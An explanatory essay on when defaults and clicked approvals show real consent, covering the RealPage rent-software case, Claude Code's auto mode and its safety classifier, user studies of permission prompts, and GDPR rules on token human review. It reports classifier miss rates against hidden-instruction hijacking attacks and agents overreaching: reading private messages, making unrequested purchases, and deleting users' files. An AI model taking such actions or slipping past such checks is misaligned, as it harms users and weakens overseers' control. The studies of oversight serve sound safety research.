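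*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Roughly, if half of a group chooses an option when they have to ask for it, an effect of this size means that about three quarters end up with it when it is the default. Most studies found that defaults worked, but several found no significant effect, and in two of them people moved away from the default. Defaults had stronger effects on consumer choices than on environmental ones, and when people saw them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. None of these studies involved an AI agent, so the average is only a rough guide to what buyers would do with a setting in a purchasing system.

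### How much acceptance reveals

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically, while letting them opt out. Of those hired under the new system, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it. If the two groups were otherwise similar, 37 of every 86 participants were in the plan only because the company had put them there. No one could tell from the payroll which participants these were.

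The same calculation works for any default. If *a* is the share of people who choose an option when they have to ask for it, and *b* is the share who end up with it when it is the default, then *a*/*b* is the fraction of those accepting the default who would have chosen the option unprompted. In the savings plan, this is 49/86, or 57%. The more a default influences people, the weaker their acceptance is as evidence that they agree with it. If a default hardly influences anyone, *a* and *b* are almost equal, and accepting it is nearly as informative as an explicit choice. If only 10% would ask for a setting but 90% keep it when it is the default, the fraction drops to 11%.

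The 57% probably underestimates how many participants favoured saving, because effort also deters people from signing up for things they want. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) found that enrolment in a company's savings plan was 28 percentage points higher when new employees had to state whether they wanted to join than when they had to sign up on their own initiative. Many people who do nothing would therefore say yes if asked, and asking them is the most direct way to find out.

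A provider of an AI agent could easily measure how much its defaults influence customers' choices. It could turn a new setting on by default for most customers, leave it off for a random tenth, and count how many of that tenth turn it on. If hardly any do, the provider should not cite the fact that other customers left it on as evidence that they wanted it.

The reason for accepting a default also matters. A buyer who keeps the 30-day rule because the settings page is hard to find has not agreed to anything. If the buyer keeps it because they trust the agent's analysis, they may sincerely think it is a good rule, but that opinion comes from the agent's analysis, so the provider can't use it as independent confirmation that the rule was sensible.

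### RealPage's auto-accept function

RealPage is the largest US supplier of software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. The federal government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the complaint accused RealPage of using competing landlords' confidential data in its recommendations and of designing two products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, to align landlords' prices. RealPage settled with the federal government without a trial or admitting anything, so the following account of its software consists of allegations.

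Every morning, RealPage's software gave property managers a recommended rent for each *floor plan*, a group of similar apartments. A manager could accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or override it. Managers could accept all the recommendations at once, but they had to reject them one by one and write a business reason each time. RealPage wanted the reason to be a factor that its model could not take into account, such as renovation work, rather than a preference for another price. The explanation went to a RealPage pricing advisor, and an advisor who disagreed took the matter to the landlord's regional manager, who was usually the property manager's boss.

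Suppose a building has 12 floor plans and its manager thinks all the recommended rents are 2% too high. The manager can accept them all at once, but disagreeing takes 12 rejections, each with a written reason, and possibly an awkward conversation with the boss. The travel agencies in *Eturas* had to take extra technical steps to exceed the discount cap, but nobody asked them to justify each larger discount to a superior.

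When a landlord switched on *auto-accept*, even the need to agree was gone, because the software applied recommendations by itself if they stayed within set limits. By default, these were a change of 3% in a day and 8% in a week. On a rent of $2,000, that allowed a rise of $60 in a day and $160 in a week without anyone looking at the price. Landlords could change the limits, turn the function off, or choose "partial" auto-accept, which applied as much of a larger change as the limit permitted. With a daily limit of 4%, for example, a recommended increase of 5% became an increase of 4%.

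According to the complaint, RealPage pushed landlords towards using auto-accept. It instructed staff in internal guidance to confirm during set-up that the function was on. Training material described the goal as building enough trust for clients to let it run with very wide limits, which amounted to accepting every recommendation. RealPage taught advisors to have an "accountability conversation" with clients who resisted wider limits.

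If a landlord did not want auto-accept, advisors were to suggest switching it on with limits of 0%, so that it would never accept a price change. A landlord who agreed gave up no control at first, but afterwards the advisor only had to argue for a wider limit, not for the function itself. A January log entry recording that the landlord enabled auto-accept would be accurate, but it would not be evidence that the landlord agreed in June to weekly increases of 8%.

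The government's figures on how often landlords followed the recommendations are harder to interpret. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final price was within 1% of it. By that measure, landlords accepted 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. Nearly 60% of final prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. The government took this as a sign that the recommendations influenced prices more than the acceptance rate suggests.

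The 85% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If recommendations rarely move by more than a few per cent a day, a manager who ignored them and kept the previous day's rent would still usually end up within 5% of the recommendation. The acceptance rate also shows that managers often departed from the recommendation despite the extra work. Those departures are good evidence of disagreement, but acceptance is much weaker evidence of agreement because a manager who was in a hurry or afraid of the boss would have accepted too.

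### The remedy in the RealPage case

The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), filed on 24 November 2025, deals mostly with confidential data, but its section V regulates the design of the software. Under that section, RealPage may not:

- offer auto-accept unless the function requires users to set its parameters individually, including the maximum increase or decrease in rent;
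- limit how far a recommendation can move from the previous day's, unless the limit is the same in both directions and the user sets the percentage;
- prohibit, discourage or impede users in any way from rejecting or overriding a recommendation;
- require users to accept recommendations, reward them for doing so, or reward its own staff for getting them to accept.

According to the complaint, the software would recommend rents above the range in the local market but never below it. The section also now requires RealPage to let users set parameters that allow recommendations to go as far below the range as above it.

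Requiring users to set auto-accept limits individually is stricter than requiring that they be *able* to change them. RealPage's customers could already change the 3% and 8%. In explaining the settlement, the Department of Justice said in one place that landlords must set the parameters and in another that they must be able to configure them, but the judgment uses the stricter wording. On the natural reading of that wording, RealPage must make users choose, much as the employer in Carroll and colleagues' study did. RealPage may not fill in the limits for them and wait to see if they object.

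The rule on symmetrical limits applies to the software's recommendations, and section V doesn't extend it to auto-accept. A landlord can still instruct the software to accept increases of up to 5% and no decreases. But that landlord has typed in those numbers, and would find it hard to blame RealPage for them later.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The judgment lasts seven years, although the government can end it after four. It doesn't settle the states' claims. Charlotte's WSOC-TV confirmed with North Carolina's attorney general that the state's case was continuing. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal had made their claims moot.

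Enforcers of section V don't need to establish whether a landlord knew about the default limits or what the landlord meant by leaving them alone, so this remedy avoids the difficulty that occupied the judges in *Eturas*. An inspector can open the software, see whether the limits are blank until a user fills them in, and count the steps needed to reject a recommendation. The judgment provides for a monitor to do this kind of work for at least three years. In *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, a law firm's commentary written before the court's approval, Albertson, Ensign and colleagues expected enforcers to look at both what a tool recommends and how easily users can choose a different price.

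The claims against the landlords, by contrast, do depend on inferences about them. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge, a landlord that settled in July, describes the theory that landlords agreed with RealPage to align their pricing by adopting and using its products. This resembles the Lithuanian Competition Council's argument that the travel agencies took part by continuing to use E-TURAS, but the landlords had signed licences and supplied their own data every day. According to the complaint, in January 2018 Willow Bridge's head of revenue management also asked her counterpart at Greystar, a competitor, how Greystar used auto-accept, and received its daily and weekly limits. That exchange is far better evidence of awareness than a function being switched on. The RealPage judgment now classes a landlord's settings as competitively sensitive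 information.

Section V leaves two of the pressures on users partly in place. It does not clearly prevent RealPage from printing "most clients choose 3%" next to an empty box, and many users would probably copy the number. It also binds RealPage but not the landlords' own managers, and it expressly allows landlords to record why their staff overrode a recommendation. A landlord that ranks its property managers by how rarely they override could restore much of the old pressure to accept recommendations.

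The retailer's AI agent could also use an empty box, proposing to exclude suppliers who want quick payment but leaving the number of days blank and the rule inactive until a buyer enters a number. A buyer who types "30" has made a decision that an excluded supplier can cite. This would be tedious for trivial settings, so the agent should reserve it for rules that affect outsiders or are hard to reverse.

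### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it originally asked the developer for approval before writing any file or running any command in the *shell*, the text interface for controlling a computer. Each of these requests is called a *permission prompt*. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced an optional alternative, which its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented as a middle path between constant prompts and no checks.

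In auto mode, an automated system called a *classifier* sorts each action as safe or risky before it runs. Safe actions go ahead without a prompt. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking for manual approval.

Less than five months later, the option became the default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. What happened to a particular user depended on what that user, or an administrator, had chosen before:

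| Situation before the change | What Anthropic did | What carrying on is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| User had never chosen a permission mode | Showed a notice in the product and started new sessions in auto mode | Very little, unless the user read the notice |
| User had chosen another default | Kept it, but might ask once whether to switch | A considered choice, if the user answered the question |
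| Team administrator had set a default | Changed nothing | The administrator's choice, not the employee's |
| Organisation on an Enterprise plan | Left auto mode optional at first, to give administrators time to review it | Nothing yet |

Users could leave auto mode with a keyboard shortcut, and administrators could set a default for their whole organisation or disable the mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the following week auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to e-mail Enterprise administrators before the default changed for their organisations. This e-mail resembles the alert that the Court of Justice wanted BAWAG, an Austrian bank, to send outside the online mailbox where it left notices.

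In several respects, this change was more considerate than the E-TURAS cap. Anthropic announced it a week ahead, where Eturas gave less than two hours' warning, and it respected choices that users had already made. Users could also leave the new default with one key combination. But the one-time question went only to people who had already chosen a different mode. Those who had never expressed a preference, and whose wishes Anthropic knew least about, got a notice that required no answer. Asking everyone once would have interrupted more people, but Anthropic would not have had to guess what they wanted.

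### Standing rules that users had already written

Many users had found ways to avoid permission prompts long before August. Some wrote standing rules, which Claude Code calls "allow-rules". Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created such a rule for shell commands. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In 25% of interactive sessions, users started the agent with all permission checks bypassed. Overall, 62% of users had either used this bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

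These users acted deliberately, so they came closer to endorsement than people who only kept a default. It is less clear what they endorsed, because many of their rules permitted far more than they appeared to. Anthropic put the users whose rules allowed any shell command at 5%, and those whose rules allowed any use of a programming language such as Python at another 43%. It regards the two kinds of rule as essentially equivalent, because a Python program can run almost any command. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had given the agent very wide powers.

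Suppose a developer is tired of approving the same Python test 30 times a day and writes a rule that lets an AI agent run Python without asking. A week later, the agent writes a short Python script that deletes a folder of customer records. The rule covers the script, but the developer was thinking about tests. They agreed to fewer interruptions and probably accepted some risk in return, but saying they agreed to the deletion would be a stretch. The rule is stronger evidence of consent if the developer knew how much it allowed, as an experienced engineer probably would.

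Auto mode suspends these very broad rules while it is running, because they would let commands skip the classifier. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. So the new default withdrew a permission that some users had expressly given, which meant more checks for them, and relaxed the controls for others who had been approving every command by hand, who now saw fewer prompts. Users in either group who ignored the notice got a change they had not asked for.

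### What a silent user has agreed to

Anthropic makes a serious case that auto mode is at least as safe as the prompts it replaced. In a controlled study, auto mode's classifier stopped many more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, used hidden instructions to try to hijack the agent in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode.

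The comparison of real sessions is limited because developers had to choose auto mode at the time, and those who did may have differed from the others in skill or in the work they gave the agent. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often serious harm occurs overall. In the hijacking tests, the latest Claude models let through only 0.09% of attacks even with permission checks bypassed, so the models themselves provided most of the protection. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found more weaknesses when it inserted attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, which cut the share of these attacks it missed from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were deliberately hard and that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

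Together, this is good evidence that Anthropic chose a sensible default, and a sensible default can be justified without anyone's consent. Automatic enrolment in a savings plan may leave employees better off even if they never thought about it. But the judgement that the default is sensible is then Anthropic's, even when users keep the setting.

Anthropic argues for auto mode partly on the grounds that many developers click through permission prompts by reflex. If so, many of them probably dismissed the notice about auto mode in the same way. A provider that cites its customers' inattention as a reason to change how commands are approved cannot easily claim that customers who stayed silent endorsed the change.

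Some users read the notice, understood it and carried on. Their silence is somewhat informative, since they could switch back in a second without penalty. But Anthropic had told them that the new mode was safer, and it spared them interruptions, so the default probably influenced them strongly. The share of users who had switched to auto mode while it was still optional would be a better measure of how many wanted it.

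Even these users agreed to a way of making decisions, not to each decision that followed. Someone who accepts auto mode accepts that a classifier will judge routine commands and will sometimes get one wrong. If it lets the agent publish confidential code, the user has not approved that. Under the old default, the user would at least have seen a prompt showing the command, even if they only glanced at it. The user bears more responsibility if they knew the work was risky, because Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A developer who read that advice and still left the agent alone with a payment system overnight took a risk that the notice does not excuse.

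An administrator's choice usually reveals more. An administrator who sets auto mode as the default for 500 developers has made a decision for the organisation, and presumably looked into it first. The developers' silence adds nothing to that decision, especially if the administrator has not told them that they may change the mode. An administrator who receives the e-mail and does nothing is like the retailer's head buyer, who has not agreed but can be blamed for not responding.

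The extension to other Claude apps makes silence harder to interpret, because it includes people who have never used a coding agent. A developer who sees "auto mode" has probably spent months approving shell commands and knows what the classifier is replacing. An office worker who asks the app to tidy a shared folder may never have seen a permission prompt, and so may not know what check the new default removes.

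## What a click on "approve" shows: measurements from AI agents

The travel agencies in *Eturas* left a message unanswered, and many Claude Code users left a new default in place. With a permission prompt, the AI agent stops and asks about one action, and the person who clicks "approve" says yes to it. This looks like a much clearer endorsement than silence.

If an approval is weak evidence of agreement, silence is usually weaker still, because someone who misses a problem in a request they have to answer would probably also miss it in a notice they could ignore. But a single e-mail about a new rule may get more attention than the sixtieth approval request of the afternoon.

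### One dangerous command per session

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it published an experiment that tested such clicks directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

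Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command and 910 approved it. Auto mode's classifier, the automated check that replaces most prompts, blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

Testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through (about 5%), and 137 of the 937 that it blocked (about 15%). They did worse where the classifier failed, which is where a human check is most valuable. Perhaps those commands were harder for both people and software to recognize as dangerous.

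Testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Part of the testers' decline may be because people who click quickly get through more prompts, and so are more likely to reach 50. But Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from these prompts, so many would be past their 50th prompt for much of the workday.

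The testers had less to lose than a developer at work because the code was not theirs, and some may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. With so many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way, but the figure still comes from paid testers in an artificial setting.

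Anthropic was also assessing its own feature. In a blog post the day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions, manual approval also did worse than auto mode. This doesn't settle the matter, because the comparison covered only flagged sessions, and a model, not a person, graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it.

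### How far an approval shifts the odds

An approval is informative to the extent that people approve safe actions more often than dangerous ones. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If we treat that as the approval rate for safe actions, and take the testers' 86.4% as the rate for dangerous ones, we can estimate how much a click reveals. The result is purely illustrative, because it joins two populations, and the 97% covers all prompts, not just safe ones:

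0.97 / 0.864 ≈ 1.12

An approval therefore multiplies the odds that an action is safe by only about 1.12. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. People would approve 9,603 of the safe requests and about 86 of the dangerous ones, which would reduce the share of dangerous actions only from 1% of all requests to 0.89% of approved ones.

Late in a long session, when people approve about 95% of dangerous commands, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by only 0.97 / 0.95, or about 1.02. Dangerous actions would then make up 0.98% of the approved requests. If the classifier also let through 97% of safe commands, passing its check would multiply the odds of safety by almost 9.

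A refusal is more informative than an approval. On the same figures, people refuse 13.6% of dangerous actions and 3% of safe ones, so a refusal multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by about 4.5. Likewise, when property managers responded to RealPage's recommended rents, an override was more informative than an acceptance.

These odds are about safety, while endorsement depends on what the person knew and meant. But someone who examined a clearly dangerous command and understood it would normally refuse it, so the testers' approvals suggest that most of them had not examined the command or had not taken it seriously. When a command is safe, careful and careless users both click "approve", and their approvals look the same in the log.

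### When the same people judge both kinds of action

Two smaller studies measured how often the same people approved acceptable and unacceptable actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of e-mails, errands and travel. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 that went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The 34 participants who had to allow or deny every action approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the overreaching ones.

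In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user in the scenario had set. Some of these looked harmless by themselves. For example, an agent might ask to send a report to the company's auditor, but the report contains individual invoices and the user has allowed the agent to share only totals.

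Each volunteer used one of four screens. The plainest was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The most informative repeated the user's restriction, showed the exact action, and stated in a sentence the combined effect of the agent's steps.

| Setting | Approved if acceptable | Approved if not | An approval multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late in a session (two populations) | 97% | about 95% | 1.02 |
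| Anthropic, whole session (two populations) | 97% | 86.4% | 1.12 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.7 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues, most informative screen | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3.6 |

The last column is higher in the smaller studies, probably in large part because judging requests was the participants' only task. Their sessions were short, and bad requests were common. Anthropic's testers had code to write and encountered one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to ordinary work with an agent. They did worst even though the command was clearly dangerous.

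The content of the prompt also matters. An approval on Hossain and colleagues' best screen was about twice as informative as one on the conventional prompt. Most of the improvement came from simply showing people the relevant facts. A plain chronological log of the same facts lowered the approval rate for forbidden requests to 32.5%, and the remaining gap between the log and the best screen could be due to chance.

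Better information took longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the best screen. People using the best screen also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

In the retailer example, the purchasing agent could ask a buyer to approve either "update supplier list" or "remove 14 flower growers, including two that you told me to keep". If the buyer approves the second version, the retailer has a much better reason to believe that the buyer accepted the removals.

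### Rules that people write for themselves

Yan also tested whether people control an agent better by setting rules in advance. Thirty-five participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Many developers write standing rules to get rid of prompts, but these participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10.

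The assistant attempted 245 overreaching actions in this group and carried out 148 of them. Users personally approved 133 of those, and the other 15 went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule. Users in this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than users who had to approve every action.

This group approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions the assistant asked them about, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action by hand. Yan warns against reading too much into this difference, because people who chose "never" for a kind of action saw no prompts about it, which left the prompts to people who were perhaps more willing to say yes.

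The 133 approvals were not necessarily all careless. The assistant asked some people for permission to call the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counted the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but a traveller might be glad of it. All 31 people in the group who received that request approved it, and their approvals may be good evidence of agreement.

Other approvals are harder to interpret. Before the simulation, participants had said how an assistant should handle certain situations. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" was later asked to approve that very thing, and in 24 they approved it. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have clicked without thinking. The later click is more specific, but the person gave the earlier answer when they had no task to finish.

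Participants reported a high level of control whichever system they used, so an overseer's report of feeling in control is weak evidence that they prevented what they didn't want.

### What practitioners report

Salerno and colleagues followed their 18 interviews with a survey of 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher.

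One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said that, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they read nothing. Salerno and colleagues conclude from accounts like these that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure, and that software should not treat them as a stable preference.

This matters in practice because some permission systems use past decisions to predict future ones. Suppose that during a hectic week in December, a buyer approves 40 orders from the same supplier out of fatigue. If the purchasing agent infers that the buyer trusts this supplier and stops asking, it is following a standing rule that the buyer never gave.

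Some practitioners pay little attention to prompts because they intend to check the result, which is sensible if they can reverse any mistakes. In the survey, 73.9% said they manually review the agent's changes. But the 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) often failed to obtain the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, even though they ran tests and inspected what an AI agent had produced. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A log of tests and opened files therefore shows that an overseer was active, but not that they evaluated the work.

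### Approvals that could not be informed

Even an attentive user can approve something without knowing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158 of them, an agent had done confirmed harm, such as deleting or overwriting someone's work. The rest described how harm could happen.

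The researchers identified a problem with user review in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make a real decision. Some reports involved both problems.

Prompts are uninformative mainly because they show a command and not its effect on the user's files. For instance, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever setup.py contains, which the user can't learn by reading the prompt more slowly. A user who approves the command without seeing the file is like the head buyer who put the coats on sale without knowing about the exclusivity clause in the order.

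Zhong and colleagues' figures cannot show how often approvals fail, because people post about failures such as a wiped drive and not about sessions where nothing goes wrong. But users were seldom the only cause of the failures in the 290 cases. The AI model contributed to 168 of them, and weaknesses in the software that runs the model and enforces its permissions contributed to 218.

### Why people stop checking

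Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. They draw on decades of research on automation, and several of the causes they discuss could explain the measurements above.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong. *Approval fatigue* occurs when people answer so many prompts that they stop paying attention to them. It is closely related to *habituation*, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. People may also lose skill as a machine does more of their work. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the operator gets less practice and so is least prepared when the machine fails.

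The last cause is the user's double role. A developer who runs a coding agent wants to finish a task but is also supposed to police the agent, and each refusal slows down the developer's own work. A buyer who has to place 60 orders by five o'clock has the same conflict if the purchasing agent is the only way to get through them.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. That fits automation bias, or habits brought from other work. The further decline within a session fits fatigue and habituation. Neither result supports loss of skill, but the experiment could not have detected it, because that would develop over months.

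The evidence that AI agents erode skill is also thinner. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' self-reports and on research into other uses of AI, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These findings make it plausible that people who supervise agents lose skill, but they do not measure that loss.

The causes have different remedies, so it helps to know which one is at work. Breaks and rotation help against fatigue, and regular work without AI preserves skill. To counter the influence of the system's suggestion, reviewers can record their own view before they see it. The remedy for the double role is a separate reviewer who gains nothing from a quick approval, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend.

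They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people are supposed to authorise while it works. The survey by Salerno and colleagues suggests a further problem with the objection, which is that many practitioners have adapted to agents by reading less.

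### Most requests are harmless

Quick approvals may reflect harmless requests rather than careless users. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If 99 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Claude Code's users approve 97%, and nobody can tell from that rate alone whether they are careful.

Careful reading also takes time. People typically needed 33 seconds per prompt with Hossain and colleagues' best screen, so 100 prompts would take 55 minutes. That may not be worthwhile for a developer who catches only one or two minor mistakes, especially if backups exist. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully.

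If people sorted requests this way, they should have slowed down at a clearly dangerous command, but most of Anthropic's testers evidently did not slow down enough to stop it. The low stakes of a test environment may explain some of the approvals, but they don't easily explain why blocking fell from about 17% to 5%, since the stakes were equally low throughout.

Someone who approves a command unread because the previous 500 were harmless may have acted reasonably, and may even have knowingly accepted a small risk in exchange for speed. That is a good reason not to blame them too readily. But they did not read the command, so their click is poor evidence that they agreed to what it did.

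### Plans get more scrutiny than single steps

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests.

Several differences could explain this. A plan comes before the work starts, is usually written in ordinary language, and describes what the user cares about, while a permission prompt interrupts the work with a technical detail. Developers also see far fewer plans, so they have less chance to become habituated to them.

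The high rejection rate of 39% shows that users who want a different plan often say so. Approval of a plan is therefore better evidence that the user liked its goal and general approach. The rate does not prove that people are good at spotting dangerous plans, because rejecting a plan can be a way of asking for a different draft. To test whether people notice dangers in plans, researchers would have to insert a dangerous step, as Anthropic did with commands.

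Suppose the purchasing agent proposes to stop ordering from suppliers who want payment within 30 days, move those orders to three larger firms, and start on Monday. A buyer who sends back the first version, asks for an exception for flower growers and then approves the second has clearly thought about the policy. If the agent had asked for permission to edit 40 supplier records one by one, the buyer could have approved every edit without realising that they added up to a policy.

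Approval of a plan covers only what the plan describes. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, but an agent can depart from its plan when it meets an obstacle. If the purchasing agent finds that the three larger firms are out of stock and signs a contract with a fourth, the buyer has not approved that contract. A new approval prompt at that point would be one of the few that deserve the buyer's full attention.

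### Testing whether approvals mean anything

A deployer does not have to guess how carefully its own staff review requests. Mitchell and colleagues list several warning signs:

- reviewers take less time, but their approval rate stays the same;
- they spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones;
- they disagree with the agent less and less often as a session goes on;
- they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

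None of these is conclusive. Fewer disagreements, for example, could mean that the agent has improved. A more direct test is to plant requests that a reviewer should refuse, as Anthropic did. Suppose the retailer mixes 20 bad orders into a month's requests, and its buyers approve 18 of them, along with 96% of ordinary orders. An approval then multiplies the odds that an order is sound by 0.96 / 0.90, or about 1.07. If the buyers approve only five of the 20, the factor is nearly 4. The estimate would be rough with so few planted orders, but good enough to tell these two situations apart.

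Mitchell and colleagues concede that such monitoring has its own problems. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers may use the figures to rate individual buyers. Buyers may then learn to satisfy the measure, for instance by waiting 20 seconds before clicking "approve" on an order they have not read. Planted test orders are harder to get around in this way, provided the buyers cannot recognise them. The retailer must also ensure that an approved test order never reaches a supplier.

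## What the law requires of human oversight

Suppose the retailer also uses an AI system to recommend which job applicants to reject, and a recruiter has to confirm each rejection. After a year, the recruiter has confirmed all 2,000 recommended rejections. The retailer tells an unsuccessful applicant that a person made every decision. The applicant replies that a recruiter who never disagreed with the system was not making decisions.

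In *Eturas*, a travel agency's failure to object to the discount cap could count as agreement with it. The applicant draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the recruiter's record, that the system effectively made the decision, and laws on automated decisions often support this view. If a reviewer merely passes on a system's recommendation, regulators and courts can treat the decision as automated. The organisation using the system then has the same obligations to the applicant as if there had been no reviewer.

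### Token reviewers under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job usually qualifies.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Leaving a pre-ticked box ticked does not count as explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

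The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer, because the article does not apply if a person really decides. Europe's data protection authorities wrote in guidelines revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. For example, a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result.

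The recruiter with 2,000 confirmations may or may not fit that example. A recruiter who read every application and agreed each time could have changed any of the results, but one who clicked through the list without reading the applications could have done so only in theory. If the retailer kept only the clicks, its records would look the same in both cases.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on how much human involvement a company must show, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, which employees in Kraków then investigated. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the employees' part was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications and knowledge, and nobody had given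 the drivers a hearing before their accounts were deactivated.

The drivers were therefore entitled to information about the logic behind the decisions. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not given two of them enough information, and held the company liable for €584,000 in penalty payments. In parallel litigation against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the Amsterdam courts applied Article 22 to automatic deductions from drivers' pay.

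Uber lost largely because it could not show what its reviewers had done. They may have examined the files carefully, but Uber knew who they were and what they had done, and the drivers did not. In *Eturas*, the Competition Council similarly lost against some agencies because it could not show what they knew. Both results put the burden of proof on the party that wants to rely on another person's apparent agreement.

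The drivers were self-employed, so a flower grower who supplies the retailer in their own name might be able to rely on Article 22 if exclusion under the 30-day rule costs them a large part of their income. A wholesaler that loses business under the rule cannot, because Article 22 protects individuals and not companies.

### When the score is the decision

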